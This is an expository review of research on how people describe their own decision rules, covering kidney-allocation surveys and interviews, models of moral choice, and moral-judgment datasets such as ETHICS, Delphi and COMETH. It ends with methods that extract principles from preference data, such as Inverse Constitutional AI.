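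## Asking people how they decide

Repeated surveys can show how consistently people choose, but not why. The obvious way to find out is to ask them. A designer who collects rules instead of choices relies on their answers, so the rules can be no more accurate than people's descriptions of how they decide.

Psychologists have disagreed for almost fifty years about how accurate those descriptions are. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. People sometimes don't notice what influenced them, and sometimes notice it without realising that it affected their response. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people instead explain their responses using general beliefs about what usually causes such responses. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge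 in Subjective Decisions*, mention two of the examples, in which people misreported what had affected their opinion of a film or their choice of socks. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a respondent who writes "I chose the younger patient" may only be repeating a common idea about what matters in a transplant.

The article became famous, but few researchers followed it up directly. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called it perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies, but knew of no research programme continuing its experiments.

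Other psychologists had participants make a long series of judgments and then give numbers for how heavily they had weighed each piece of information. The researchers compared these numbers with weights from a linear regression. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, point out that studies of this kind from the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everybody adds up weighted features. Someone who used a simpler rule could therefore describe it perfectly and still appear not to know their own weights.

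### Homes and films

Morris and colleagues avoided this assumption by fitting several kinds of rule to each person's choices. They ran five studies with 1,144 participants. In three of them, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them they would have to report it.

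Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered. They also said whether they had used each of three simplifications: deciding on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute they considered, and noting which option was better on an attribute but not by how much. These combine into six strategies. Someone who uses the last two together counts the attributes that favour each option. The standard weighted sum, with no simplifications, was the best fit for only 40% of participants.

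| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Each person's three most important attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Participants who named their full strategy correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the reported weights rose and fell exactly in line with the fitted ones. About half the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which makes a perfect correlation easy to get, but the correlations are still fairly high when those people are excluded. They were also higher than most specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the home experiments to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and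 nobody predicted more.

A high correlation can hide a difference that matters for allocation. Suppose a person's real weights on three attributes are 4, 2 and 1, with zero on the other six, and the person reports 4, 3 and 2. The correlation is 0.96, but the top attribute outweighs the other two combined only under the real weights. A designer who used the reported weights would rank the attributes correctly but decide some of the hardest cases wrongly.

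People did worse at naming their strategy. Between a third and a half got all of it right, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. Some apparent mistakes could be near ties, in which the named strategy fits the choices almost as well as the best one. This was probably uncommon, because when participants named the wrong strategy, it fit their choices on average only about a sixth as well as the best-fitting one.

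The other two studies tested whether people had worked out their weights by remembering what they chose. New participants saw all of one earlier participant's choices and tried to report that person's weights and strategy, with a bonus for accuracy. Their average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the original participants'. The original participants were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the correct strategy. Morris and colleagues think direct introspection is the most plausible explanation, but they don't claim to have proved it, because people also know things about themselves that an observer doesn't.

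For someone collecting rules, where this knowledge comes from matters less than that it exists. A designer who reads other people's choices and writes rules on their behalf, as Steed and Williams did for self-driving cars, is in roughly the same position as an observer. The results for homes and films suggest that such a designer would do better to ask people how they decide.

Individuals' accuracy in describing how they decide ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the tests and questionnaires that Morris and colleagues tried predicted it. These included scales on which people rate their self-insight, so a designer can't screen participants by asking how well they know themselves.

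The conditions may also have made reporting unusually easy. Cash and Oppenheimer object that classic studies often required more than 100 judgments, which probably tired people and pushed them towards ranked strategies they wouldn't normally use. The same objection applies to 100 choices between homes, and might help explain why so many people settled on one attribute. In Cash and Oppenheimer's own method, participants make only 14 choices among three homes, then rate each attribute from 1 to 9 and divide 100% between the attributes. Dividing a fixed total is closer to what a weighted vote needs, because people can't call everything important. Scores from this method were reliable when participants repeated it a day or two later, and people who knew their weights better tended to be happier with their choices.

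In both designs, people described choices they had just made. The shortcut would involve asking people for their rules in advance, and Morris and colleagues say their results don't cover how people expect to make future choices.

### Moral choices may be harder to report

Morris and colleagues warn that in choices about other people, participants may prefer not to know their own biases, or may know them and not want to report them. A respondent who favoured thin people over fat ones in the Moral Machine would have a motive for either. The resulting errors would be systematic, because people would mostly leave out the preferences they disapprove of. This is less of a concern for preferences that few people are ashamed of, such as wanting a large kitchen.

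Bartels (2008), in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, found that people's judgments about moral dilemmas depended partly on how strongly they said they agreed with rules against causing harm, and also on whether the dilemma drew attention to moral rules or to consequences. A person could therefore hold the same rule throughout a survey but apply it more in some questions than in others because of how the researchers wrote them.

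Asking for reasons may also change the choices. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports on a study in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms, but not to consequences. The first kidney survey warned respondents that they would have to explain themselves, which may have brought their choices closer to rules they could defend. A designer who wants people's considered views might not mind that effect.

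### Twenty interviews about kidneys

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public in 2024 for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), which provides the most detailed accounts of moral strategies. Participants imagined helping a hospital committee design allocation rules. They said which patient features should and should not count, judged three pairs of patients while explaining their reasoning, and then rated how well five general strategies described what they had done.

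The interviewers built each participant's first pair of patients from two features the participant had called relevant, one favouring each patient. Everyone saw the same second and third pairs, taken from the contested comparisons in the repeated surveys. In the second pair, years of life, dependents and weight favoured patient A, while patient B had waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours. Fourteen of the 20 participants chose A.

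A survey would have recorded the same answer, A, from three participants who reached it in different ways. One considered only dependents, life expectancy and obesity relevant, and all three factors favoured A. Another counted three points for A and two for B, then added that dependents and years of life deserved extra weight anyway. The third thought the difference in waiting time was too small to matter and based the decision on years of life.

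The interviews also bear on the question Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg raised about age. Eight participants used age as a stand-in for life expectancy, so "choose the younger patient" only approximates their rule and would give the wrong answer about a young patient with little time to gain. Others objected that using age is discriminatory, and two would use it only to give lower priority to patients much older than the rest.

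Ten of the 20 participants applied thresholds to a feature or treated it in some other non-linear way. Four changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered. One of these had said that working hours shouldn't count, then hesitated over the second pair because the ability to work seemed to indicate a better quality of life. A designer who collected this person's rules at the start would have recorded one that the person soon questioned. Six participants were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their answer.

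When interviewers showed participants the five strategies, most gave the highest ratings to if-then rules and to weighing features by priority. Many picked weighing as the best description, but they could say only which features weighed more, not by how much. That would be enough to rank rules, which was all the popularity weights did in the first kidney survey, but not to decide whether two less important features together should outweigh the main one. Many participants also confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as policy. The recommendation may be more useful for an allocation system, but it is poor evidence of whether people know how they choose.

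Twenty volunteers are too few to estimate how common these strategies are, and three pairs are too few to test whether someone's explanation predicts their choices. The studies of homes and films collected enough choices to check people's reports, but those choices weren't moral ones. Researchers could ask each person for a rule, collect a hundred kidney choices from them, and compare the rule with a model fitted to that person alone.

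### Thresholds, small differences and counting

A *threshold* turns a quantity into a yes-or-no question. Some interviewees cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. One explained that the suffering would be enormous whether one or two children lost a parent. Others thought waiting time mattered only once it reached five to ten years. The interviewers had told everyone that this was the average life expectancy on dialysis, so these interviewees probably took their threshold from the survey's background information.

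*Ignoring small differences* is a different rule, because it depends on the gap between the patients instead of on either patient's value. A two-year gap in waiting time might not count whether the patients had waited one and three years or seven and nine. As a labelling function, it could look like this:

```
longer_wait(A, B):
    gap = years_waiting(A) - years_waiting(B)
    if gap > 2: return +1     # vote for A
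    if gap < -2: return -1    # vote for B
    return 0                  # small gap: abstain
```

Both rules are easy to write as code, which is an advantage the shortcut has over an additive model that multiplies each raw number by a weight. But the number 2 needs a basis, and the participant who dismissed a two-year gap did so in one particular pair and never stated a general limit.

*Tallying* means counting the features that favour each patient and choosing the patient with more. It corresponds to an unweighted majority vote among one-feature rules, so a majority vote would accurately describe how people who tally decide, as well as being a convenient way to combine rules.

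Other interviewees considered features in order. One looked at years of life first and turned to dependents only if the years were close. A vote can't reproduce this lexicographic rule with some tolerance in general, because the second feature should count only when the first is nearly tied. The importance of a feature could also depend on another feature. Two interviewees cared about dependents only if the dependents were young, or if the patient was young enough to suggest that they were.

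Rules that ignore small differences can produce circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This can happen, for example, if someone prefers the patient who has waited longer, but treats gaps of two years or less as ties and breaks them by years of life gained.

| Patient | Years waiting | Years of life gained |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 10 |
| Y | 2 | 15 |
| Z | 0 | 20 |

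This person chooses Y over X and Z over Y, because both gaps in waiting time are small. But X has waited four years longer than Z, so the person chooses X over Z. No set of scores for the three patients can reproduce these choices, since Z's score would have to be both higher and lower than X's. Tallying can also produce circular choices when features have three or more levels.

### Editing features before comparing them

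In response to the interviews, Cousins and colleagues designed a type of model that can express more of these rules than a weighted sum. The model first edits each feature, for example by reducing the number of dependents to "none" or "some", by letting extra years of life count for less and less, or by dropping the feature altogether. It then combines the edited features of both patients to choose between them.

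Cousins and colleagues derive the form of the model from a few axioms, which are conditions that a person's probabilities of choosing one patient over another should satisfy:

- Swapping the order in which the patients appear makes no difference, so if the probability of choosing X over Y is 70%, that of choosing Y over X is 30%.
- The probabilities for X against Y and for Y against Z are enough to work out the probability for X against Z.
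- For any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is some other patient who would produce that probability in a comparison.
- The effect of changing two features of a patient at once can be worked out from the effect of changing each one alone.

Together, these conditions imply that each feature has its own editing function h_i, and that the probability of choosing patient x over patient y is:

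P(x over y) = σ(Σ [h_i(x_i) − h_i(y_i)])

Here x_i and y_i are the two patients' values for feature i, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the total into a probability. If σ is the logistic function, this is a Bradley–Terry model in which the patients' scores come from their edited features. The second axiom then means that odds multiply, so if X beats Y 70% of the time and Y beats Z 70% of the time, X should beat Z about 84% of the time.

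Logistic regression is the special case in which every editing function is a straight line, h_i(x_i) = w_i x_i, so a second dependent must add exactly as much as the first. A threshold function could instead set h to 0 for no dependents and 1 for one or two.

Cousins and colleagues also relax the fourth axiom so that one feature can change how the model edits the others. Years of life could then count only for patients without dependents.

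The derivation helps explain the formula but gives weaker grounds for applying it to a survey. In Study One of the repeated surveys, patients had four features with three values each. The 81 possible patients can't produce every probability between 0 and 1, so the third axiom fails. More importantly, the formula gives each patient a single total and compares the totals, so it can't represent someone who is more likely to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The formula can therefore represent thresholds on a patient's own values, but it can't fully represent a person who ignores small differences or who tallies features with several levels.

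Cousins and colleagues describe the axioms as an account of how people would ideally want to decide, and acknowledge that people sometimes break them. They leave open whether a model built on these axioms copies a person's actual process or a tidier version of it.

### What the accuracy figures can't decide

Cousins and colleagues tested the model on people from the repeated surveys, fitting each person separately. They also simulated five deciders who followed rules based on the interviews. The first gave patients one point each for having more life to gain than the other patient, having dependents and having waited more than six years. It then added random noise and chose the patient with the higher total.

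| Model | Study One, 15 people | Study Two, 40 people | Five simulated deciders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Additive model with a curve for each feature | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The two-stage model was clearly better than logistic regression only on the simulated deciders, which were designed to use thresholds and similar rules. A standard additive model with curves did almost as well on them, so most of the improvement probably came from fitting curves instead of straight lines. The two-stage model did not beat the simpler methods on one of the five simulated deciders, which tallied features. We would expect this, because tallying can produce circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), which the model rules out.

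With simulated deciders, researchers know the true rule and can check whether a model has found it. For the first decider, the two-stage model recovered both the step from no dependents to some and the step at six years. Logistic regression recovered neither step, although it predicted 74% of this decider's choices, compared with 76% for the two-stage model.

Nobody can check a real person's rule this way. For P4 in Study One, the participant mentioned earlier, the two-stage model found a threshold for dependents and an interaction with years of life that logistic regression missed, but it was only slightly more accurate (78% against 76%). Each participant in this study gave about 383 usable answers, and the researchers kept 30% of them for testing, so a two-point difference is two or three answers in each test.

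A third model, a decision tree fitted to P4's choices, also found the threshold for dependents and the interaction with years of life, but it was right only 70% of the time. If P4 does decide this way, the less accurate tree was a better guide to P4's reasoning than logistic regression. If not, both the tree and the two-stage model found patterns that weren't there. Cousins and colleagues inferred the rule from P4's choices and didn't compare it with any explanation from P4, so we can't tell which is true.

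Agreement therefore doesn't identify the rule. One of Cousins and colleagues' proofs shows that a model based on differences between patients' scores can fit any pattern of choices, even a circular one, as long as the order of presentation doesn't matter. If the patients have scores of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every pair has a different gap, so a difference of 6 can only mean the patient with 8 against the patient with 2. A large enough table could then list the person's choice for each difference, and its perfect fit would reveal nothing about how the person decided.

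Less artificial rules can also be hard to tell apart. Suppose one person always prefers the patient with more dependents, and another cares only whether a patient has any. When dependents don't decide the choice, both people apply the same ranking of the other three features. If patients are equally likely to have zero, one or two dependents, the two people can disagree only when one patient has one dependent and the other has two, which happens in 22% of random comparisons. In about half of those, the other features also favour the patient with more dependents, so the two people would give the same answer in about 89% of all comparisons.

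A few hundred random answers might separate these two rules, but a fitted model is harder to rule out because it can adjust its other weights to compensate. A better test is to ask about cases where the candidate rules disagree. For example, patient A could have two dependents while patient B has one and slightly more life to gain. Someone who cares only whether a patient has any dependents should choose B, and someone who always favors the patient with more dependents should choose A. Researchers would need to repeat the question in different forms, since people waver on close calls. They could also use people's stated rules to choose the questions, so self-reports would be useful even when they are only partly accurate.

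### Whether prediction is enough

Some designers may not care which rule is correct, because if two models make the same choices, patients get the same treatment. Cousins and colleagues accept a version of this argument for online recommendations, where predicting clicks may be enough, but reject it for decisions such as kidney allocation, because nobody has a list of right answers to check the predictions against and people therefore have to judge the reasoning itself.

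The argument also depends on future cases resembling those in the survey. Patients in Study One had at most two child dependents. For a patient with five, the fitted logistic regression would give the dependents five times the weight of one, while a model with a threshold would give them no more weight than one. A designer would have no reason to expect this disagreement from the survey, where the two models matched respondents about equally often. Even someone who cares only about prediction has a reason to find out which rule people follow, unless the system will be used only on cases like those in the survey.

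Some interviewees wanted the reasoning to match as well. One worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might rank priorities differently. Others hoped the system would be more impartial than they were. Three participants had doubts about features on which they thought they were biased, such as dependents for those with children. A model that copied their reasoning would copy the bias too. When these participants state a rule that departs from their choices, the rule could be a correction they would want the system to keep.

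Keswani and colleagues found that 13 of the 20 people thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. An overseer needs to see the rule to question it. This is easier with the two-stage model than with a neural network, because each editing function can be drawn as a simple graph. Cousins and colleagues have not yet tested whether users understand these graphs or trust a system more after seeing them.

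## Judgments about written situations

Kidney patients and Moral Machine characters are described by a fixed list of features, so a program can apply "choose the younger patient" without interpreting anything. Everyday moral problems need interpretation first. If a man tells his sister that he likes her painting when he doesn't, somebody has to decide whether the case is about honesty, kindness or both before applying any rule to it. Several research teams have collected judgments about situations described in ordinary sentences and trained language models to predict those judgments.

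### How the collections were made

Social Chemistry 101, which Forbes and others released in 2020, is the collection closest to stated rules. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a set of crowdsourced rules of thumb, each paired with an action and a judgment of that action. Much of the material came from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and other users vote on whether they were in the wrong, so the rules are largely about strangers' conduct. To find out whether the crowdworkers follow these rules themselves, researchers would have to ask the same people to judge further cases.

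*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples in five parts. Four parts draw on the philosophical ideas of justice, duty, virtue and utilitarianism. In one example from the part on duty, someone asks another person to walk the dog, and the model must predict whether people would accept the excuse that the dog had a walk 30 minutes ago. The fifth part, on commonsense morality, has about 21,000 scenarios, and the model must predict whether the narrator clearly should not have done what they describe. Mechanical Turk workers wrote about 10,000 short scenarios, and the researchers took about 11,000 longer ones from Reddit.

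Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, combined material from ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 and three other datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgments. They used it to train Delphi, which gives a moral verdict on any situation a user types in. The 1.7 million figure overstates the variety of the evidence because, as Talat and colleagues point out, one of the other datasets reuses Social Chemistry 101, and the same Reddit forum supplied all or much of the material for three of the five. It also doesn't show how many people hold a view.

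### What a consensus filter removes

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted clear-cut examples, so they avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and asked workers to write one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator doesn't. They kept a short scenario only if at least four of five other workers agreed on its label.

Suppose a share p of all potential workers would call an action wrong, and the five answer independently. The chance that at least four agree, in either direction, is:

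p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + (1 − p)⁵ + 5p(1 − p)⁴

| Workers who would call the action wrong | Chance of passing the filter | Chance that a scenario that passes has the minority's label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | no minority |
| 60% | 42% | 21% |
| 70% | 56% | 6% |
| 80% | 74% | 1% |
| 90% | 92% | under 0.1% |

The vote alone would therefore let through more than a third of scenarios on which people are evenly divided, and each would then have a label that seems to have at least 80% support. The instructions to the writers probably excluded more of the contested scenarios than the vote did.

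The researchers filtered the long scenarios much more strictly, keeping only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement on the verdict. If people voted independently, a post that divided opinion evenly would have almost no chance of passing. But Reddit users can read each other's comments before they vote, so some of these large majorities may partly reflect conformity.

Removing contested cases makes rules harder to compare because, as in the kidney survey, sensible rules differ mostly on those cases. A high score on clear-cut scenarios can show that a model treats theft as wrong, but it gives little evidence of how the model would weigh theft against hunger.

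Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 long scenarios on which Reddit users split roughly evenly, and tested whether models were less certain about these than about clear-cut ones. Three models scored between 56% and 69%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The best model of 2020 averaged 71% on the ordinary ETHICS test and 48% on a deliberately harder one, but these scores are now only of historical interest.

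The researchers also asked workers in India to relabel the short commonsense test scenarios. The workers' majority answer matched the original label 93.9% of the time, and the researchers suspect many mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms. This is weak evidence of agreement between cultures, because the Indian workers saw only scenarios on which the first group had already agreed.

### Delphi and the people behind its data

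Delphi could respond to small changes of context. It judged killing a bear to be wrong, killing one to save a child acceptable, and killing one to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi gave the correct judgment on 92.8% of Norm Bank examples held out from training, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general language model of the period.

How answers were scored matters more today than the model's lead over GPT-3. Talat and colleagues report that three Mechanical Turk workers rated whether each of the model's free-form answers was plausible, and the majority decided. This test is easier to pass than one that checks whether a model picks the same option as a respondent. A worker might find both "it's rude" and "it's understandable" plausible answers to the same situation, but would have to choose one in a pairwise comparison.

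Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, asked which general principles Delphi had learned from these individual cases. They point out that agreement on cases can't answer this question. For example, Delphi rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one, but a utilitarian and someone who thinks both acts are wrong could each accept that ranking. The researchers therefore adapted three standard questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's moral outlook.

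On the first questionnaire, Delphi's answers gave the most weight to personal autonomy, followed by religious and purity concerns, then community. On the second, they gave the most weight to care and fairness and the least to group loyalty. On the third, which measures two parts of utilitarianism, they fully supported treating everyone's welfare as equally important but never supported harming someone for the greater good.

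Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi tends to mirror the moral views of the groups who annotated its data. Earlier research found that younger Americans rely mainly on autonomy, and that American liberals put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives do. Mechanical Turk workers in the United States tend to be younger and more liberal than the US population as a whole.

The match is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. None of the five datasets recorded its annotators' politics, and for some we know only that the annotators worked on Mechanical Turk. Nobody gave the annotators the questionnaires. Delphi also agreed with every original statement in one part of the second questionnaire, so the researchers had to distinguish the principles by whether it rejected milder opposites of those statements, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history". The scores may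 therefore partly reflect how Delphi handled words like "rarely" and "sometimes".

### Learning rules for contested situations

For *Morality is Contextual* (2025), Morlat, Nahon and colleagues wrote 300 scenarios intended to divide people, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and joining an illegal protest. Each of 101 participants, most of them Spanish or French, judged 50 scenarios by answering "blame", "neutral" or "support", which gives about 17 answers per scenario. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. The published percentages correspond to ten people supporting the farmer, four neutral and three blaming him.

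Their system, called COMETH, learns when people accept an action and when they don't:

1. A language model reduces each scenario to its main action, such as "to steal", and a program groups scenarios with the same action.
2. Within each action, a second program groups scenarios that received a similar mix of answers.
3. A language model lists features that the scenarios in each group share, such as the victim's consent, and checks every scenario for them.
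4. A statistical model learns how strongly each feature points to each group. It assigns a new scenario to a group and predicts that group's most common answer.

The learned weights are readable. In the euthanasia scenarios, for example, explicit consent points towards a group in which most people supported the act. Unlike a heuristic, these rules come from participants' verdicts, and nobody asked them for their reasons.

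Morlat and colleagues say that COMETH roughly doubles agreement with the majority, from about 30% for language models alone to about 60%. Part of this gain comes from models that failed to follow instructions. Llama, one of the two small models tested, gave unusable answers 20% to 55% of the time, depending on the prompt. The published scores for models alone average 44%, but the table apparently counts unusable answers as matches, because it lists Llama at 100% on euthanasia for a prompt to which it never gave a usable answer. Counting unusable answers as failures lowers the average to 30%.

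Qwen, the largest of the three models, always answered in the required format, so it gives a cleaner comparison. Its average rose from 44–46% alone to 57–63% with COMETH, but results varied greatly between actions. The ranges below cover the different prompts.

| Action | Qwen alone | Qwen with COMETH |
|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 54% | 90–92% |
| Stealing | 30–36% | 76–82% |
| Euthanasia | 10–24% | 62–76% |
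| Illegal protest | 58–68% | 52–56% |
| Lying to support someone | 56–60% | 30–40% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 42–46% | 26–36% |

COMETH did much better on three actions and worse on the other three. It learned from the survey answers, while Qwen on its own saw none of them. A fairer test would give Qwen some of the answers too, or compare both with a simple program that always predicts the most common verdict for each action.

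The small number of answers per scenario is another weakness. COMETH starts a new group when a scenario's mix of answers differs too much from every existing group. The researchers set the cut-off using artificial samples of 1,000 answers, where chance differences are tiny. With 17 answers, roughly one scenario in eight would exceed the cut-off even if its true mix of opinion matched an existing group exactly. Some of the learned contexts may therefore be noise, although COMETH merges similar groups.

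Agreement with a majority also isn't comparable with the figures for the kidney and self-driving car surveys, which count matches with individual respondents. Predicting "support" for the farmer counts as fully correct, although seven of the 17 participants answered differently. If the kidney survey were scored against majorities, the popularity-weighted vote would score 96% instead of 86%, because it picks the more popular patient in 27 of the 28 pairs.

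### The same verdict for different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) reports both verdicts and reasons for 500 ETHICS items, 100 from each part. The researchers left out items that a model could answer from word cues or general knowledge. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each item, and seven language models judged the same items under the same instructions.

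Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict of three annotators on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.1% of the time, although every item had passed a consensus check when ETHICS was built. We calculate that another similar annotator would match the majority 88% to 93% of the time, depending on whether disagreement is concentrated in a few items or spread evenly. The models' verdicts were therefore about as close to the majority as another annotator's would be, or slightly further away.

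Annotators and models chose their reasons from fixed lists. When they judged an action wrong, for example, they could select one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth or keeping promises. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that two judges both selected by the number that either selected. If one judge picks harm and the other picks harm and disrespect, the overlap is 0.5. For questions with a single reason, they used the share of matching answers.

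| Reasons compared | Two annotators | Annotator and model | Two of the three commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense items | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, duty items | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Why an excuse fails or succeeds | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason in justice items | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

The overlap between models and people is much lower for principles than for verdicts, but so is the overlap among people. The extra gap between people and models is 0.03 to 0.10. The annotator-and-model column also includes four weaker open models, so the commercial models may be closer to people than that column suggests.

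The models departed from people in a consistent direction, which is the stronger evidence of a difference. In one duty item, someone who should pay at a toll booth refuses because they stole the car. The annotators and models all rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. The models seem to have responded to the theft rather than to whether it excused the driver from paying. Across the duty items, the annotators chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38%, while the commercial models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

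This could matter in new cases. Someone who rejects the excuse as irrelevant should also reject an irrelevant but innocent one, such as having borrowed the car, while a system that rejects the excuse because theft is wrong might accept the innocent one. But Machidon and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, and psychologists have raised the same doubt about people's explanations. Testing how people and models judge the innocent excuse would be more informative than asking for their reasons.

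The sample is also narrow, since all five annotators have a broadly Central European background. The researchers' own view of what is morally substantial shaped the selection of items. The comparison of reasons covers only three of the five parts of ETHICS, because annotators gave their reasons for the other two in free text.

### Can respondents be the standard?

All these scores treat people's verdicts as the right answers, which Talat and colleagues call a category error. They contrast moral judgments with a contest Francis Galton described in 1907, in which the average of many guesses at an ox's weight came very close to the truth. Anyone could check the ox's weight, but moral questions have no answer we can verify. The average of moral judgments often just reflects the majority view, and majorities can be prejudiced. Talat and colleagues give the example of discrimination against Roma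 people, which most people in some parts of Europe support.

They also reject the claim that Delphi only describes what people think. A description can record disagreement, but a single verdict on a new situation is an instruction to the user. They argue that societies correct their moral mistakes through debate, which Delphi's users can't have with it, and they call the result "populism without democracy".

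*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) argues that facts about what people do or believe don't imply what they ought to do, even if everyone agrees. For example, the fact that few people are honest doesn't imply that dishonesty is ethical. A designer could add the premise that machines ought to reflect observed human values, but that premise is hard to defend because most people cheat a little and some societies have accepted slavery.

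They apply this to the additive model of Moral Machine choices. They accept the model as a summary of preferences but think it fails as a guide to right action. If its designers leave out race to avoid copying prejudice, they have made an ethical choice that was not based on the data. The same is true of the kidney survey, which left out race, and of ETHICS, which left out divisive topics.

Jiang and colleagues answer with an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 he proposed working upwards from people's moral judgments, and in 1971 he added constraints from a theory of justice. On this view, the theory should sometimes change to fit common judgments, and widely held beliefs should sometimes give way to justice. Delphi is meant to do only the first part, working upwards from people's judgments. Jiang and colleagues add that AI systems already make decisions with moral consequences,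 and that models without Delphi's training, such as GPT-3, showed worse moral judgment.

This reply implies that respondents' verdicts need correcting by some other standard, which is much of the objection. Delphi's developers had already made such corrections. Fraser and colleagues report that after users posted examples of Delphi's mistakes, the developers updated the software to prevent racist and sexist verdicts and made clear that the website was only a research demonstration. The comparison with GPT-3 is a good argument for using moral judgments in training, but it doesn't show that the majority is right.

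Another reason to consult people is that a principle often can't be applied without facts about what they value and believe, which is why Kim, Donaldson and Hooker themselves want to keep observation. If the principle is to respect autonomy, for example, it might matter whether patients would consent to a system that favours the young. A survey could help answer that, but its questions would have to be about consent rather than about which of two patients should get the kidney.

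Consultation can also be a matter of fairness to the people who have to live with a decision. Steed and Williams rely on this idea when they propose collecting heuristics from affected users, who deserve to be heard whether or not they are right. This argument doesn't infer what is right from what people think, but it requires more than high agreement. The people affected must be asked and be able to challenge the result. Delphi's annotators were crowd workers rather than people affected by its verdicts, and Talat and colleagues note that the annotators had no control over the model's later judgments.

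## Principles that language models extract from preference data

Delphi returned verdicts but gave its users no rule to dispute. Other researchers have tried to infer rules by showing a language model people's choices and asking it for principles that would explain them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a procedure with a measurable goal. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a training method that Bai and others published in 2022. In that method, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge which of two answers is better. Findeis and colleagues reverse the process by starting with the judgments and inferring the principles from them.

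Most of this work uses ratings of chatbot answers. In a typical comparison, someone reads two replies to the same question and marks the better one, so the extracted principles tend to concern politeness, detail or format. Few of the choices are moral dilemmas. The same procedure could be used unchanged on choices about which of two patients should get a kidney, but we can't infer how well it would work on them from its scores on chatbot answers.

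### From choices back to principles

The goal is to find the list *c* that gives the highest value of:

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

Here p_o stands for the choices people made, and p_M(c) for the choices a language model M makes when its instructions contain the list c. Trying every possible list would take forever, so Findeis and colleagues approximate the best one in five steps:

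1. **Propose.** A language model sees one comparison at a time, including the person's choice, and suggests several principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. **Cluster.** A program converts each principle into numbers that reflect its meaning and groups similar principles together.
3. **Remove duplicates.** The program keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
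4. **Test.** A language model applies each remaining principle to the comparisons. For each one, it answers that the principle favours the first option, favours the second or is not relevant.
5. **Filter.** The program drops principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of comparisons or wrong more often than right. It ranks the others by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top few, usually five.

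An extracted principle therefore works just like a labelling function:

| | Labelling function | Extracted principle |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the rule | A person states it and somebody writes it as code | A language model proposes it after seeing a choice |
| Vote | The code returns A, B or an abstention | A language model answers A, B or "not relevant" |
| Coverage | Share of comparisons with a vote | The same, under the name "relevance" |
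| Agreement | Share of votes that match the respondent | The same, under the name "accuracy" |
| Combining the votes | Majority vote or a label model | A language model reads the whole list and decides |

Steed and Williams, though, wanted rules so that nobody would have to collect many choices. The method of Findeis and colleagues requires choices from the start and uses them to rank the principles. In the kidney survey, a label model could not produce such a ranking from the rules' votes.

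The ranking rewards broad principles. For N comparisons:

right votes − wrong votes = N × coverage × (2 × accuracy − 1)

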